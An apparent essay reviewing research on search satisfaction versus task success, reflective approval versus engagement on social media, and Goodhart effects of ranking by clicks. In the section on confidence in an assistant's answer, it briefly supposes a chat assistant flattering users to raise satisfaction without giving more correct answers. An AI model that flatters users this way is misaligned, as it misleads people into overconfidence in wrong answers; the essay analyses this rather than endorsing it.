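In *Understanding Web Search Satisfaction*, assessors rate searches for tasks such as finding the baggage restrictions for a flight to the US. Suppose a traveller only wants to know where to pack her power bank. The rules require it to go in the cabin because its lithium battery can catch fire.

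| Judgement | Question | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Is this page about what she typed? | Usually a paid assessor |
| Usefulness | Does this page help with her task? | The traveller, or an assessor who knows the task |
| Task success | Did she end up with the right answer? | Someone who knows the right answer |
| Searcher satisfaction | How well did the search meet her needs? | The traveller |

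A review of the best power banks for travel can be relevant to the query "power bank flight" without being useful to the searcher. Assessors can judge relevance without knowing what the searcher is trying to do, and researchers can reuse the judgements to compare many search engines. Usefulness is more closely related to satisfaction than relevance is. However, *Constructing and meta-evaluating state-aware evaluation metrics for interactive search systems* (Markwald, Liu and Yu, 2023) points out that a page's usefulness to one person doesn't carry over to other people or other queries.

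Searcher satisfaction is mostly evaluative rather than hedonic, since people often search for information they don't expect to enjoy reading, such as baggage rules. Researchers define it in different ways. *Modeling Action-level Satisfaction for Search Task Satisfaction Prediction* (Wang, Song and colleagues) counts a search as satisfying if the searcher believes she has found the answer, even if the answer is wrong. *Predicting Searcher Frustration* (Feild, Allan and Jones) defines satisfaction as the fulfilment of a person's information need, which is closer to task success.

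On the first definition, the power bank search can end in four ways.

| | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | She finds the airline's page within a minute | She finds the rule after eight queries and a lot of contradictory advice, and still isn't sure |
| Wrong answer | She reads a confident forum post that says checked luggage is fine, and stops looking | She finds nothing clear and puts the power bank in her suitcase anyway |

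The traveller who trusts the forum post is the hardest of the four to detect. Her session is short, she would give it a good rating, and she won't learn of her mistake until she gets to the airport, if at all.

### Satisfied failures and unsatisfied successes

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *"Satisfaction with Failure" or "Unsatisfied Success"*, compared success with satisfaction in complex searches. Matsumura (2018), a software engineer, summarised the results in slides for a talk. The searcher was satisfied but had failed in 28.3% of cases, and had succeeded but wasn't satisfied in 12.0%, so the two measures disagreed 40.3% of the time. Two unrelated yes-or-no judgements that each split evenly would disagree half the time.

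These percentages also put a limit on how far one can trust a satisfied searcher. Let $x$ be the percentage of searches that were both successful and satisfying. Then $28.3 + x$ per cent were satisfying and $12.0 + x$ per cent were successful, so the satisfaction rate was 16.3 points higher than the success rate whatever $x$ is. Since $x$ can't be more than 59.7, the share of satisfying searches that had failed was

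$$\frac{28.3}{28.3 + x} \geq \frac{28.3}{88.0} \approx 32\%.$$

At least three in ten satisfying searches had failed, and the true share was higher unless every unsatisfied searcher had succeeded.

Matsumura's slides don't describe the tasks or how the study scored success, and both could change the percentages a lot. A marker who wanted every baggage restriction listed would fail many people who had learned most of them. People may also notice failure more easily when a question has a short answer, so the 40% probably doesn't apply to ordinary searches.

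Liu and colleagues also examined which factors were related to satisfaction and perceived usefulness, including how readable and credible the documents were. Readability could plausibly explain why some searchers are satisfied despite failing their task, because a clear forum post is pleasant to read whether or not it is true.

An older experiment also suggests that people are worse at judging the outcome of complex searches than simple ones. In *Ordinary Search Engine Users assessing Difficulty, Effort, and Outcome* (2012), people did 12 search tasks in a laboratory. Of the 53 users, 41 judged the outcome correctly on every simple task, but only 15 did so on every complex one. A single mistake excluded a user from these counts, and they don't show whether people overestimated or underestimated their success.

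### Effort and expectations

Someone who spends 20 minutes finding an answer is likely to be less satisfied than someone who finds the same correct answer in one. Feild and colleagues' experiment shows how often people are frustrated during searches that succeed. In 2009 they gave 30 people, mostly graduates in computer science or engineering, questions that no single web page answered, such as how many dead pixels a MacBook needed before Apple would replace it. Participants rated their frustration after each query and their success at the end of each task.

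Searchers considered themselves highly successful on 131 of the 211 tasks, but reported some frustration on 46 of these (35%). They were frustrated on 72 of the other 80 tasks (90%). Because they rated their own success, they knew they had done less well on the remaining eight tasks and didn't mind. Someone who happily accepted a wrong answer would have counted as successful.

Common reasons for frustration included off-topic results, tasks that took more effort than expected, and uncorroborated answers. People can be dissatisfied with a correct answer if nothing corroborates it, like the traveller who found the rule but wasn't sure of it.

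Effort can also make success more likely. *Struggling and Success in Web Search* (Odijk, White and colleagues, 2015) cites an experiment by Ageev and colleagues in which the more successful searchers made more queries and looked at more pages. A persistent searcher may therefore find the right answer more often than an impatient one but enjoy the search less.

But success and satisfaction often rise and fall together. Odijk and colleagues also mention a study in which hints written for a specific task improved both, while generic hints made both worse.

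Searchers' expectations also affect their satisfaction. Markwald and colleagues compare a field study, in which 30 people rated their own everyday searches for a month, with a laboratory study, in which 50 students searched for information on nine set tasks. The field searches returned a higher proportion of irrelevant pages, but people gave 72% of their queries one of the top two satisfaction grades, compared with 53% in the laboratory. Markwald and colleagues suggest that people with a loosely defined aim are happy to find something relevant, while people with a set task are dissatisfied until they complete it. The two studies also had different participants, which might explain the difference instead.

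### Searchers who struggle

Odijk and colleagues studied struggling searchers in a week of Bing logs from June 2014. They looked for tasks of at least three queries in which the first two led to no clicks, or only to pages that the person left within ten seconds. They counted a task as successful if its last query led to a click followed by at least 30 seconds of inactivity, and as unsuccessful if that query led to no click or only to a visit of less than ten seconds. They left out tasks that fell in between.

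About 40% of the nearly 7.5 million struggling tasks were successful. The more queries people had already made, the more likely they were to make another. They also carried on more often in unsuccessful tasks, perhaps because they didn't want to waste the effort they had already put in.

In one example, someone wanted to watch the US Open golf tournament live. The first two queries were too general and the third included the wrong year. The fourth, "watch us open live streaming", led to a click within three seconds, and the session ended almost 18 minutes later. The person could have spent those 18 minutes watching golf or hunting for a link that worked, so the search may have failed even though it looks successful.

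The 40% is therefore an estimate of the share of searches that ended the way successful searches usually do. A traveller who found the wrong forum post on her third query and read it for 40 seconds would count as successful. If she had instead read the correct rule in the list of results without clicking, she would have counted as unsuccessful.

A successful search can also look unsuccessful in the logs. Wang and colleagues describe a woman who wanted to know which metals float on water. She made five queries on two search engines in about three minutes and left most pages within seconds. Two models that relied on her behaviour over the whole task predicted that she was dissatisfied, but she rated the search as satisfying, and a human editor confirmed that her answer was correct. Wang and colleagues' own model correctly predicted that she was satisfied. It estimated separately whether each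 query and click had satisfied her, so it could give more weight to the successful last query.

### Gain for effort

Companies often treat search satisfaction as a yes-or-no matter. Jiang, Awadallah and colleagues argue in *Understanding and Predicting Graded Search Satisfaction* that this hides differences among satisfied searchers, who account for about 80% of searches in earlier datasets. They propose that satisfaction depends on what a searcher gains compared with the effort the search takes.

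To test this, Jiang and colleagues paid crowd workers to retrace 476 Bing searches, each with at least two queries. Three workers rated each search from 1 to 5 for satisfaction and each query's results from 0 to 2 for usefulness. The researchers defined a search's gain as the sum of its usefulness ratings, and its effort as the number of queries.

| Measure | Correlation with satisfaction |
|---|---|
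| Gain | 0.27 |
| Effort | −0.24 |
| Gain ÷ effort | 0.77 |

The last correlation is impressive, but the ratio is less informative than its name suggests. If the $n$ queries have ratings $q_1, \dots, q_n$, then

$$\frac{\text{gain}}{\text{effort}} = \frac{q_1 + \dots + q_n}{n},$$

which is just the average rating of the queries. So workers were more satisfied with searches whose results they found more useful on average, and it would be surprising if they weren't, since the same workers gave both ratings. They were also guessing at the satisfaction of strangers. Markwald and colleagues cite a study in which assessors' judgements of satisfaction correlated only moderately with those of the searchers themselves.

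Jiang and colleagues found that measures of effort were critical for telling very satisfied searchers from satisfied ones. This makes sense if both groups found what they wanted but the very satisfied group did so with less effort.

Gain per query also differs from utility. Two very useful queries have a total gain of 4, or 2 per query. If the traveller makes a third query that is somewhat useful, her total gain rises to 5 but her gain per query falls to 1.67. She is still better off as long as what she learned from the third query was worth the few seconds it took.

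### Bing's utility metric

*Beyond Success Rate* (Machmouchi, Awadallah and colleagues, 2017) describes a metric that Microsoft adopted for the thousands of experiments it runs on Bing each year. The metric treats a search as a timeline of actions, classifies each action as good or bad for the user, and adds up the results, accounting for how long each lasted. In tests on Bing logs, it tracked satisfaction ratings better than predicted success did and was more sensitive to differences between versions of Bing.

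In an invented scoring scheme, a long visit to a page adds 3 points, and each query after the first and each page abandoned within seconds subtracts 1. The traveller who finds the rule after eight queries, five abandoned pages and one long visit scores $3 - 7 - 5 = -9$. The traveller who trusts the forum post makes one query and one long visit, so she scores 3.

A metric like this would have helped with the Bing bug, when worse results led to more queries. But Machmouchi and colleagues call it "utility" because it estimates how fulfilled people feel. The forum reader's net benefit is negative if the airline takes her suitcase off the plane, even if she felt fulfilled. The finding that the metric beats success rates also shows only that it is a better guide to satisfaction. A measure of success can't be expected to predict satisfaction perfectly, since the two often diverge.

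### Averages of satisfaction grades

Researchers often average satisfaction grades, which makes sense only if the steps between grades are equal. Liu and Han tested this assumption in *5 − 4 ≠ 4 − 3*, using 15,337 queries from four datasets in which people had rated their satisfaction with each query's results on a five-point scale. For each pair of neighbouring grades, Liu and Han drew 1,000 random pairs of queries, one query from each grade, and measured how much the results and the searchers' behaviour differed.

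One of their measures is the proportion of relevant pages among the first ten results. The table shows how much higher this proportion was, on average, for the better grade.

| Dataset | 5 against 4 | 4 against 3 | 3 against 2 | 2 against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory searches on set tasks | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Field study with 50 people | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Field study with 30 people | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

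In the laboratory, queries graded 2 had two more relevant pages in the first ten than queries graded 1, while queries graded 4 and 5 hardly differed. In both field studies, the largest difference was between grades 2 and 3.

Uneven steps can make an average misleading. Suppose that everybody gives version A of a search engine a 4, while 80% of people give version B a 5 and the other 20% give it a 1. Version B has the higher average, at 4.2. But if we add up the laboratory steps, results with a grade of 4 have 0.25 more relevant pages per result than those with a grade of 1, and results with a grade of 5 have 0.27 more. Version A therefore scores 0.25 above the lowest grade, and version B scores only

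$$0.8 \times 0.27 + 0.2 \times 0 \approx 0.22.$$

By this measure version A has better results.

The uneven steps may come from the relevance measure rather than from uneven spacing in people's feelings. Going from no relevant pages to two can turn a failed search into a successful one, while going from seven to nine makes little difference. The pattern also depended on the measure. Many measures showed no significant difference between the top two steps, and in the fourth dataset some showed a bigger step from 4 to 5 than from 3 to 4.

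Liu and Han still think satisfaction grades are useful. Reporting how many people gave each grade is an easy precaution, since an average of 4.2 would hide the fifth of users who gave version B the lowest grade.

### Confidence in an assistant's answer

These experiments used conventional search engines, so they can't show how often people accept a wrong answer from a chat assistant. But an assistant can replace eight queries with one question, and if less effort makes people more satisfied, they should be happier with a wrong answer from an assistant than with one they found through repeated searches. They may also miss the contradictory pages that would have made them doubt it. An assistant that flatters its users could raise their satisfaction further without giving more correct answers.

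An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to use a search engine or an assistant to answer questions with known answers. Before their answers are marked, they would say how likely each one is to be right. Their overconfidence is their average confidence minus the percentage they got right. The figures below are invented.

| | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
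| Search engine | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| Assistant | 90% | 75% | 15 points |

The assistant's users do better here and are also more overconfident. The assistant would be the better tool if people always acted on their first answer. But someone who is 70% sure about her power bank may ring the airline, while someone who is 90% sure probably won't. If the search engine's users check and correct half of their mistakes and the assistant's users check nothing, the error rate falls from 35% to 17.5% for the search engine and stays at 25% for the assistant. Researchers who stopped at the first answer would pick the wrong tool, so they should also record what people do next.

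### When to aim for satisfaction and when to aim for success

Satisfaction is the better target when only the searcher can judge the result, as with ideas for a birthday present. It is also better for choosing between equally accurate versions, because it reflects the effort people had to make. A company that wants people to come back also has a commercial reason to care about satisfaction, although Hu and colleagues found only a moderate link.

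Task success is a better target than satisfaction when mistakes are serious and hard for people to notice, as with drug doses and tax deadlines. People usually look these up because they don't know the answer, so they can't judge well whether they found it.

The choice matters even more when engineers use satisfaction to train a ranking system. In *A Task Level User Satisfaction Metric and its Application*, Awadallah, Song and He asked many searchers whether they were satisfied with their whole task. They trained a model on the answers and used it to separate clicks that led to satisfaction from clicks that didn't, which improved estimates of how relevant each page was. This sensibly discounts clicks on disappointing pages, but a forum post that satisfies everyone who reads it would also look relevant, and the search engine might then show it to more people.

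A company can't check every answer, but it can keep a set of questions with known answers and reject any new version that does worse on them. It could then use satisfaction to choose among the versions that remain. It would also have to update the set when facts such as airline rules change.

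## Considered approval: what people endorse on reflection

Someone can search for her ex-boyfriend's holiday photos, find them within a minute, and wish she had never looked. The search succeeded, and she may have rated it satisfying, but it doesn't have her considered approval.

### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this kind of conflict in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another clip. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, like the meta-preferences behind a guilty pleasure. In Frankfurt's main example, an unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to stay off it, and wants to act on the desire to stay off it. A willing addict has the same craving but is happy to act on it. Frankfurt also imagines a "wanton", who has desires but doesn't care which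 of them he acts on.

Frankfurt is mainly concerned with which desire a person wants to act on. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts, for example, might want to feel their craving so that she can understand it, but not want to take the drug.

The viewer who meant to sleep resembles the unwilling addict, though the pull he feels may be much weaker. He resembles the willing addict when he spends an evening watching silly clips with his sister. Another viewer may never have thought about how he spends his evenings, and a company would be wrong to count his lack of disapproval as approval.

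A second-order desire can also be hasty or badly informed. A teenager might wish she didn't enjoy romance novels only because her friends laugh at them. Considered approval therefore requires reflection and information as well as a second-order desire.

### Films that people rent and don't watch

Psychologists make a related distinction between "want" options, whose benefits are mostly immediate, and "should" options, whose benefits mostly come later. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, tested whether people favour "should" films more when choosing for the future than for tonight.

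Milkman and colleagues analysed 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that sent DVDs by post. Customers listed the films they wanted next, had three at a time at home, and paid no late fees. They were choosing for a future evening when they listed a film, and for the same evening when they picked one to watch from those at home. Using ratings of 500 films by 145 Americans, the researchers estimated how far each film in the catalogue was a "should" rather than a "want", with documentaries scoring high and horror films low.

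Customers kept "should" films longer, but the effect was small. A film one standard deviation closer to the "should" end stayed in the house about 2% longer. The film with the highest "should" score, a 1942 war documentary called *Kokoda Frontline*, would stay about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. When customers rented two films in a row, they returned them in reverse order 13.3% of the time if the first was more of a "should" film than the second, and 11.3% if it was less of one.

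Milkman and colleagues attribute this to present bias, the tendency to give immediate rewards extra weight. But perhaps people are rarely in the mood for a serious film and are glad to have one in the house when they are. In that case, keeping it on the shelf is sensible.

Milkman and colleagues reply that the effect was about 38% smaller for customers with one standard deviation more rental experience, and that people wouldn't unlearn a sensible habit. They also asked 121 other people why they had returned films in reverse order. Most (64.5%) said the "want" film had simply been more appealing at the time, but 31.4% said they were saving the "should" film for the right mood. So present bias probably explains much of the delay, but not all of it.

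The study is also only indirect evidence about approval. Strangers rated the films, so we don't know whether a customer who rented a documentary thought she ought to watch it.

### How much reflection each measure demands

Researchers can measure approval in several ways, which I have ordered below roughly by how much thought they require.

| Measure | What people do | Reflection | Main weakness |
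|---|---|---|---|
| Item survey | Say whether they want more posts like this one | A few seconds | Covers one post, not the evening |
| Later regret | Say the next day whether they wish they had done something else | Some, with hindsight | Depends on memory and on how things turned out |
| Choice for one's future self | Choose today what to watch next week | Some, away from the temptation | People may misjudge their future mood |
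| Payment to give up a product | Say how much money they would need to stop for a month | More, because real money is at stake | The price can include habit and fear of being left out |
| Informed deliberation | Weigh evidence and reasons, perhaps after trying the alternative | Most | Slow, expensive, and open to influence from the organisers |

The order isn't strict, since people can name a price without thinking or agonise over a single post. Regret is especially hard to place. The viewer who stayed up late may regret it because he was tired in a meeting the next morning. If his boss had cancelled the meeting, he might not have regretted the same evening.

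### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) used an item survey to test whether Twitter's algorithm showed people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed.

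Participants then rated the tweets from both sets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they answered "no", "indifferent" or "yes" when asked whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it when they use Twitter. They also rated the tweet author's emotions and their own. If they considered a tweet political, they said whether it was hostile to the other political side.

Milli and colleagues averaged each person's ratings and divided the difference between the two timelines by the standard deviation across people for the most recent tweets:

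$$d = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{algorithm}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{recent}}}{\sigma_{\text{recent}}}.$$

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
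| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If people's averages follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would move a typical timeline from the 50th percentile for anger to about the 68th. A difference of 0.06 would move it only to the 52nd percentile for how much people want to see its tweets.

Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm doesn't cater to users' stated preferences. That is fair for political tweets, where people liked the algorithm's choices less, but too strong for tweets in general, where they liked its choices slightly better. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, even though it did little overall to give them more of what they said they wanted.

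The participants were younger and more often Democrats than American Twitter users in general. They also answered calmly in a paid survey that took about half an hour, which may have made angry tweets less tempting than they are in everyday use.

### When people ask for tweets they agree with

Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on the survey answers. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest, breaking ties at random. This timeline had less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's.

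But the political improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference may therefore favour content that people already agree with.

This might not happen on a real platform, which has far more than 20 tweets to choose from. People may be willing to read polite tweets from their opponents, but half of this small pool came from an algorithm that favoured engagement.

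Ties also give the platform room to improve the feed. If a user says "yes" to 12 tweets and the feed has ten places, the platform can drop the two most hostile ones without overriding any of her answers. Milli and colleagues broke ties this way and found that it greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

As with likes, people can approve of each tweet in a timeline without approving of the timeline as a whole. Someone might want to see one furious post about a new law but feel miserable after reading ten.

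### Designing a whole feed

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked people to think about whole feeds. They began with a survey of Americans aged 18 to 24, who had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight new posts to show how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. Kim and colleagues counted a gap when a participant engaged with low-quality news but gave that category no more than one coin.

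The researchers chose 20 interviewees who had all shown a gap between what they engaged with and what they approved of, to learn how people make sense of it. The interviews therefore can't show how common the gap is. Choosing interviewees this way also partly explains why these 20 people gave more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them more.

The threshold may also be too generous. If it applied to each kind of post separately, an even split would put 1.25 coins on each, so people with no strong preferences could easily seem to have a gap.

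In the interviews, each participant designed a feed for one of three imaginary people, such as an undecided 18-year-old. They ranked posts from a set of 15 while explaining their reasons aloud, then compared the result with a feed ranked by engagement. Their feeds overlapped with the engagement feed less than random feeds did. They put credible sources near the top, and 11 of the 20 participants named accuracy or trustworthiness as a value, while five named entertainment. Most also found their own feeds more satisfying than the engagement feed.

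Kim and colleagues used imaginary people partly so that participants wouldn't feel pressure to make themselves look good. This probably helps, but it also means that participants judge what is good for someone else, which may differ from what they want for themselves. For example, a participant might think that an undecided 18-year-old should read both Fox News and CNN, but not want to read either himself.

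The same difference may explain why these feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement feed, whereas the Twitter users' answers favoured their own side. Kim and colleagues see their result as a sign that stated preferences need not create echo chambers. But their participants chose for somebody else from a deliberately mixed set of posts, so the Twitter audit is better evidence about what people want in their own feeds.

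### Ranking by chosen values

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people rank their feeds by general values. They used 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. The language model GPT-4o rated how strongly each tweet expressed each value, from 0 to 6, and users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1. If $v_{ij}$ is the rating of tweet $i$ for value $j$ and $w_j$ is the user's weight, the tweet's score is

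$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{19} w_j v_{ij}.$$

Suppose a user sets caring to 1, achievement to −0.5 and everything else to 0. A tweet rated 4 for caring and 2 for achievement then scores $4 - 1 = 3$.

In two experiments in 2025, people tried to tell this kind of feed from Twitter's own ranking. When the feed used a single value that mattered to them, 141 people picked the right one in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. They were right 72.6% of the time if they had changed one value and 61.5% if they had changed more than one.

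The new rankings were almost unrelated to Twitter's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06 among the 47 people who could adjust all 19 values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this to show that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. I think that conclusion is too strong, because a random order would also be unrelated to Twitter's.

People can also recognise their values in a feed without wanting to read it. Someone may sincerely value tolerance and still find 20 posts in a row about it preachy. The experiments show that people's chosen values noticeably changed their feeds, but to test approval, researchers would have to find out whether people still wanted the new feed after using it for a while.

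### Paying for a platform to disappear

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked whether people would prefer a platform not to exist. More than 1,000 American college students put a price on deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks in three different situations:

- they deactivate while everybody else carries on
- they deactivate when researchers are also paying the other participating students at their university to do so
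- all participating students deactivate, including them, and they can either ask for money or pay to make it happen

The researchers used a standard method in which a randomly chosen price determines whether a deal goes ahead, so people do best by answering honestly. Suppose a student would quit for $40 but asks for $60. If the price is $50, she misses a deal she would have been glad to accept.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
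|---|---|---|
| Average payment users need to quit alone | $59 | $47 |
| Average payment they need if the others are quitting | $40 | $36 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $28 | $10 |
| Active users who are worse off because the platform exists, by this measure | 64% | 48% |

The newsletter article *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* gives slightly lower figures from a later version: 60% and 46% of users, and payments of $24 and $6. In the published article, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) still find that the platforms' value is positive by the standard measure but negative once effects on non-users are included.

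Students who quit alone lose the platform and also get left out of what everybody else is doing there. If $V_{\text{alone}}$ is the payment they need to quit alone and $N$ is the value of being a non-user while others carry on, compared with nobody using the platform, then the value of the platform's existence is

$$V_{\text{existence}} = V_{\text{alone}} + N.$$

For TikTok, $-28 = 59 + N$, so $N$ is about −$87. For Instagram, $N$ is about −$57. TikTok looks valuable on the standard measure because using it protects people from a loss that TikTok itself creates.

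Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, describe a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product because others do, though they would prefer it not to exist. People can fall into this trap without being impulsive or mistaken. A student could think carefully about her use of Instagram, endorse it because all her friends are there, and still wish that nobody had it. Whether she approves therefore depends on whether the alternative is quitting alone or nobody having it.

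Some students may have offered money because they disapprove of other people using TikTok, rather than because its existence makes their own lives worse. Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps and found that people clearly wanted those apps to exist. A general dislike of phones or technology companies is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a dislike of TikTok in particular could still explain the offers.

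The students also knew that the mass deactivation would happen only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of their university. For Instagram, they put the chance of this at about 45% on average. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so doubts about the plan probably don't explain the result.

### Trying life without Facebook

People who have used a platform daily for years may not know what their lives would be like without it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Compared with people who kept their accounts, they spent more time offline, both with friends and family and watching television alone. They also reported slightly higher well-being but knew less about the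 news.

When the experiment ended, they used Facebook less than the others and needed less money to give it up again.

Participants may have learned something relevant about life without Facebook, in which case their later, lower price was closer to considered approval than their first. But a month away could also have weakened a habit, making Facebook easier to give up even if their opinion of it hadn't changed. Asking them why they wanted less money would help distinguish these explanations.

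They also quit while most of their friends stayed, so the experiment can't show how they would have felt if everybody had left, which is what the students in the TikTok and Instagram study cared about most.

### Is behaviour the more honest witness?

A sceptic could say that asking people what they endorse on reflection only measures what they think is polite to say. Few people will tell a researcher that they would rather read insults than science. It is also easier to say that you want balanced news than to spend an evening reading it, so how people spend their evenings may be better evidence of what they want.

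This is a serious problem for surveys, and especially for hour-long interviews in which people think aloud. But the wish to look respectable can't explain all of the results. The timeline based on Twitter users' answers had about as much hostility towards their opponents as the algorithm's, which we wouldn't expect if they were trying to look civil. The students who would pay to be rid of TikTok were also making choices about real money.

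People's choices can also conflict with each other. A Quickflix customer chose the documentary when she made her list and the action film when she sat down to watch. Both choices are revealed preferences, and anyone who trusts only the second has to explain why the later choice counts for more. The same problem arises with the people in the earlier experiment who set time limits on their own apps.

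A better objection is that reflection can be mistaken. Two participants in the study by Kim and colleagues wanted to build educational and trustworthy feeds, but they knew little about American news sources and ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts. People can also be too hard on themselves. Someone who keeps reading that games are a waste of time may regret an evening of playing online, even though it was the only time he talked to his friends that week.

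Better information and asking more than once would help in both cases, though people could still be wrong. But if a company ignores its users' judgement whenever it thinks they are wrong, it has to rely on its own judgement, and the company earns money when users stay.

Researchers could also make it easy for people to act on what they say. Suppose a platform offers a one-tap switch to a feed with less anger, and most people say they want it. If they try it and turn it off within a week, they probably didn't want it much. If they leave it on for months but still click on the angry posts that get through, their clicks are a poor guide to the feed they would choose.

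## Why more engagement can mean more or less benefit

Clicks can be a poor guide to what people want but still better than none. People click on some posts because they are worth reading and on others because they are hard to ignore. A platform that selects posts by clicks will usually get more of both, but its users benefit only from the posts worth reading.

### Selecting on a mixed signal

Suppose that the engagement a video gets is the sum of its value to the viewer, $V$, and its pull, $P$, which keeps people watching without doing them any good. Value and pull are independent and follow normal distributions, with variances of 1 and 4. If a video gets 5 units more engagement than average, its expected extra value is

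$$5 \times \frac{1}{1 + 4} = 1,$$

and the other 4 units are pull. With the variances reversed, the same video would carry 4 units of extra value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the general formula, in which selection divides its effect between the goal and the noise in proportion to their variances.

With the original variances, engagement correlates with value at

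$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 4/1}} \approx 0.45,$$

using a formula from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). That may sound encouraging, but four-fifths of what the platform gains by selecting on engagement is pull. Optimisation mostly increases whichever component varies more among the available videos, even if the other one is what the platform cares about.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this problem regressional Goodhart and compares it to picking basketball players by height alone. Expecting less from high scores, here by multiplying extra engagement by 0.2, corrects the estimate but doesn't help the platform choose, because shrinking every score by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged.

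Knowing the kind of video helps if the variances differ between kinds. Suppose gossip videos have the original variances and science videos have the same variances swapped, with the same averages. A gossip video with engagement 5 units above average then has an expected extra value of 1, while a science video only 2 units above average has 1.6. The platform should show the science video, even though it gets less engagement.

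If value and pull are related, selecting on engagement can even reduce value. The general formula for a video $e$ units above average is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid e] = e \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V) + \operatorname{Cov}(V,P)}{\operatorname{Var}(V) + \operatorname{Var}(P) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(V,P)}.$$

If value has a variance of 1, pull has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, videos with more pull tend to have less value. A video whose engagement is 5 units above average is then expected to have a value 1.25 units below average. This can't happen if value varies more than pull, because the covariance can't be negative enough. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls the case where value varies more benign.

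Nobody has measured these variances for a real feed. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* argues that behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. This would suggest that pull varies a lot, but the paper doesn't estimate how much.

The example also leaves out the viewer's time. If each unit of pull makes him give up 0.3 units of value from something better, the video with 1 extra unit of value and 4 of pull leaves him slightly worse off ($1 - 4 \times 0.3 = -0.2$).

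### A model of one more video

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, take into account that users could spend their time on something else. They imagine a platform whose operators want to make users happy but can see only what users do. In their model, each user has an impulsive system, which reacts to the video on screen, and a reflective system, which plans ahead.

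After each video, the reflective system can still benefit from the next one with probability $q$. Otherwise, it gains nothing more that session. Until then, each video is worth $v$ on average. Watching a video also means giving up $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. With probability $p$, the impulsive system automatically continues to the next video, and the reflective system can end the session only when this doesn't happen. Kleinberg and colleagues call $q$ the span of the content and $p$ its moreishness, the quality that makes it hard to stop eating potato chips.

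A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the user is still benefiting and wants to stay. He always watches one video, watches a second with probability $q$, a third with probability $q^2$, and so on, which adds up to $1/(1-q)$ videos on average. In the second phase he would rather leave but keeps watching for as long as the impulsive system continues. This adds $p + p^2 + \dots = p/(1-p)$ videos, which are worth nothing to him and still cost $W$ each. Altogether,

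$$\text{expected length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p},$$

$$\text{expected utility} = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away. With $v = 2$ and $W = 1$, the formulas give:

| Moreishness $p$ | Span $q$ | Expected length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
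| 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |

Kleinberg and colleagues offer an explanation for why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. In their example, a platform gradually makes its videos more moreish, and sessions double in length from 5 to 10 before the user quits. They prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the level that maximises session length leaves the user with zero utility.

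In the last row, sessions last 8 videos because users have more to gain from them. Sessions in the third row are just as long, but users get only a quarter as much utility. A platform that tested each change against the first row would see the same increase in average session length.

An analyst who looked at individual sessions could tell these two cases apart, because 12.5% of sessions end after one video in the last row and only 5% do in the third. But swapping $p$ and $q$ doesn't change the distribution of session lengths. If $p$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.75, session lengths are distributed exactly as in the third row, but the utility is 0 instead of 2, so no amount of data on session length can distinguish this case from the third row.

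### When longer sessions are better

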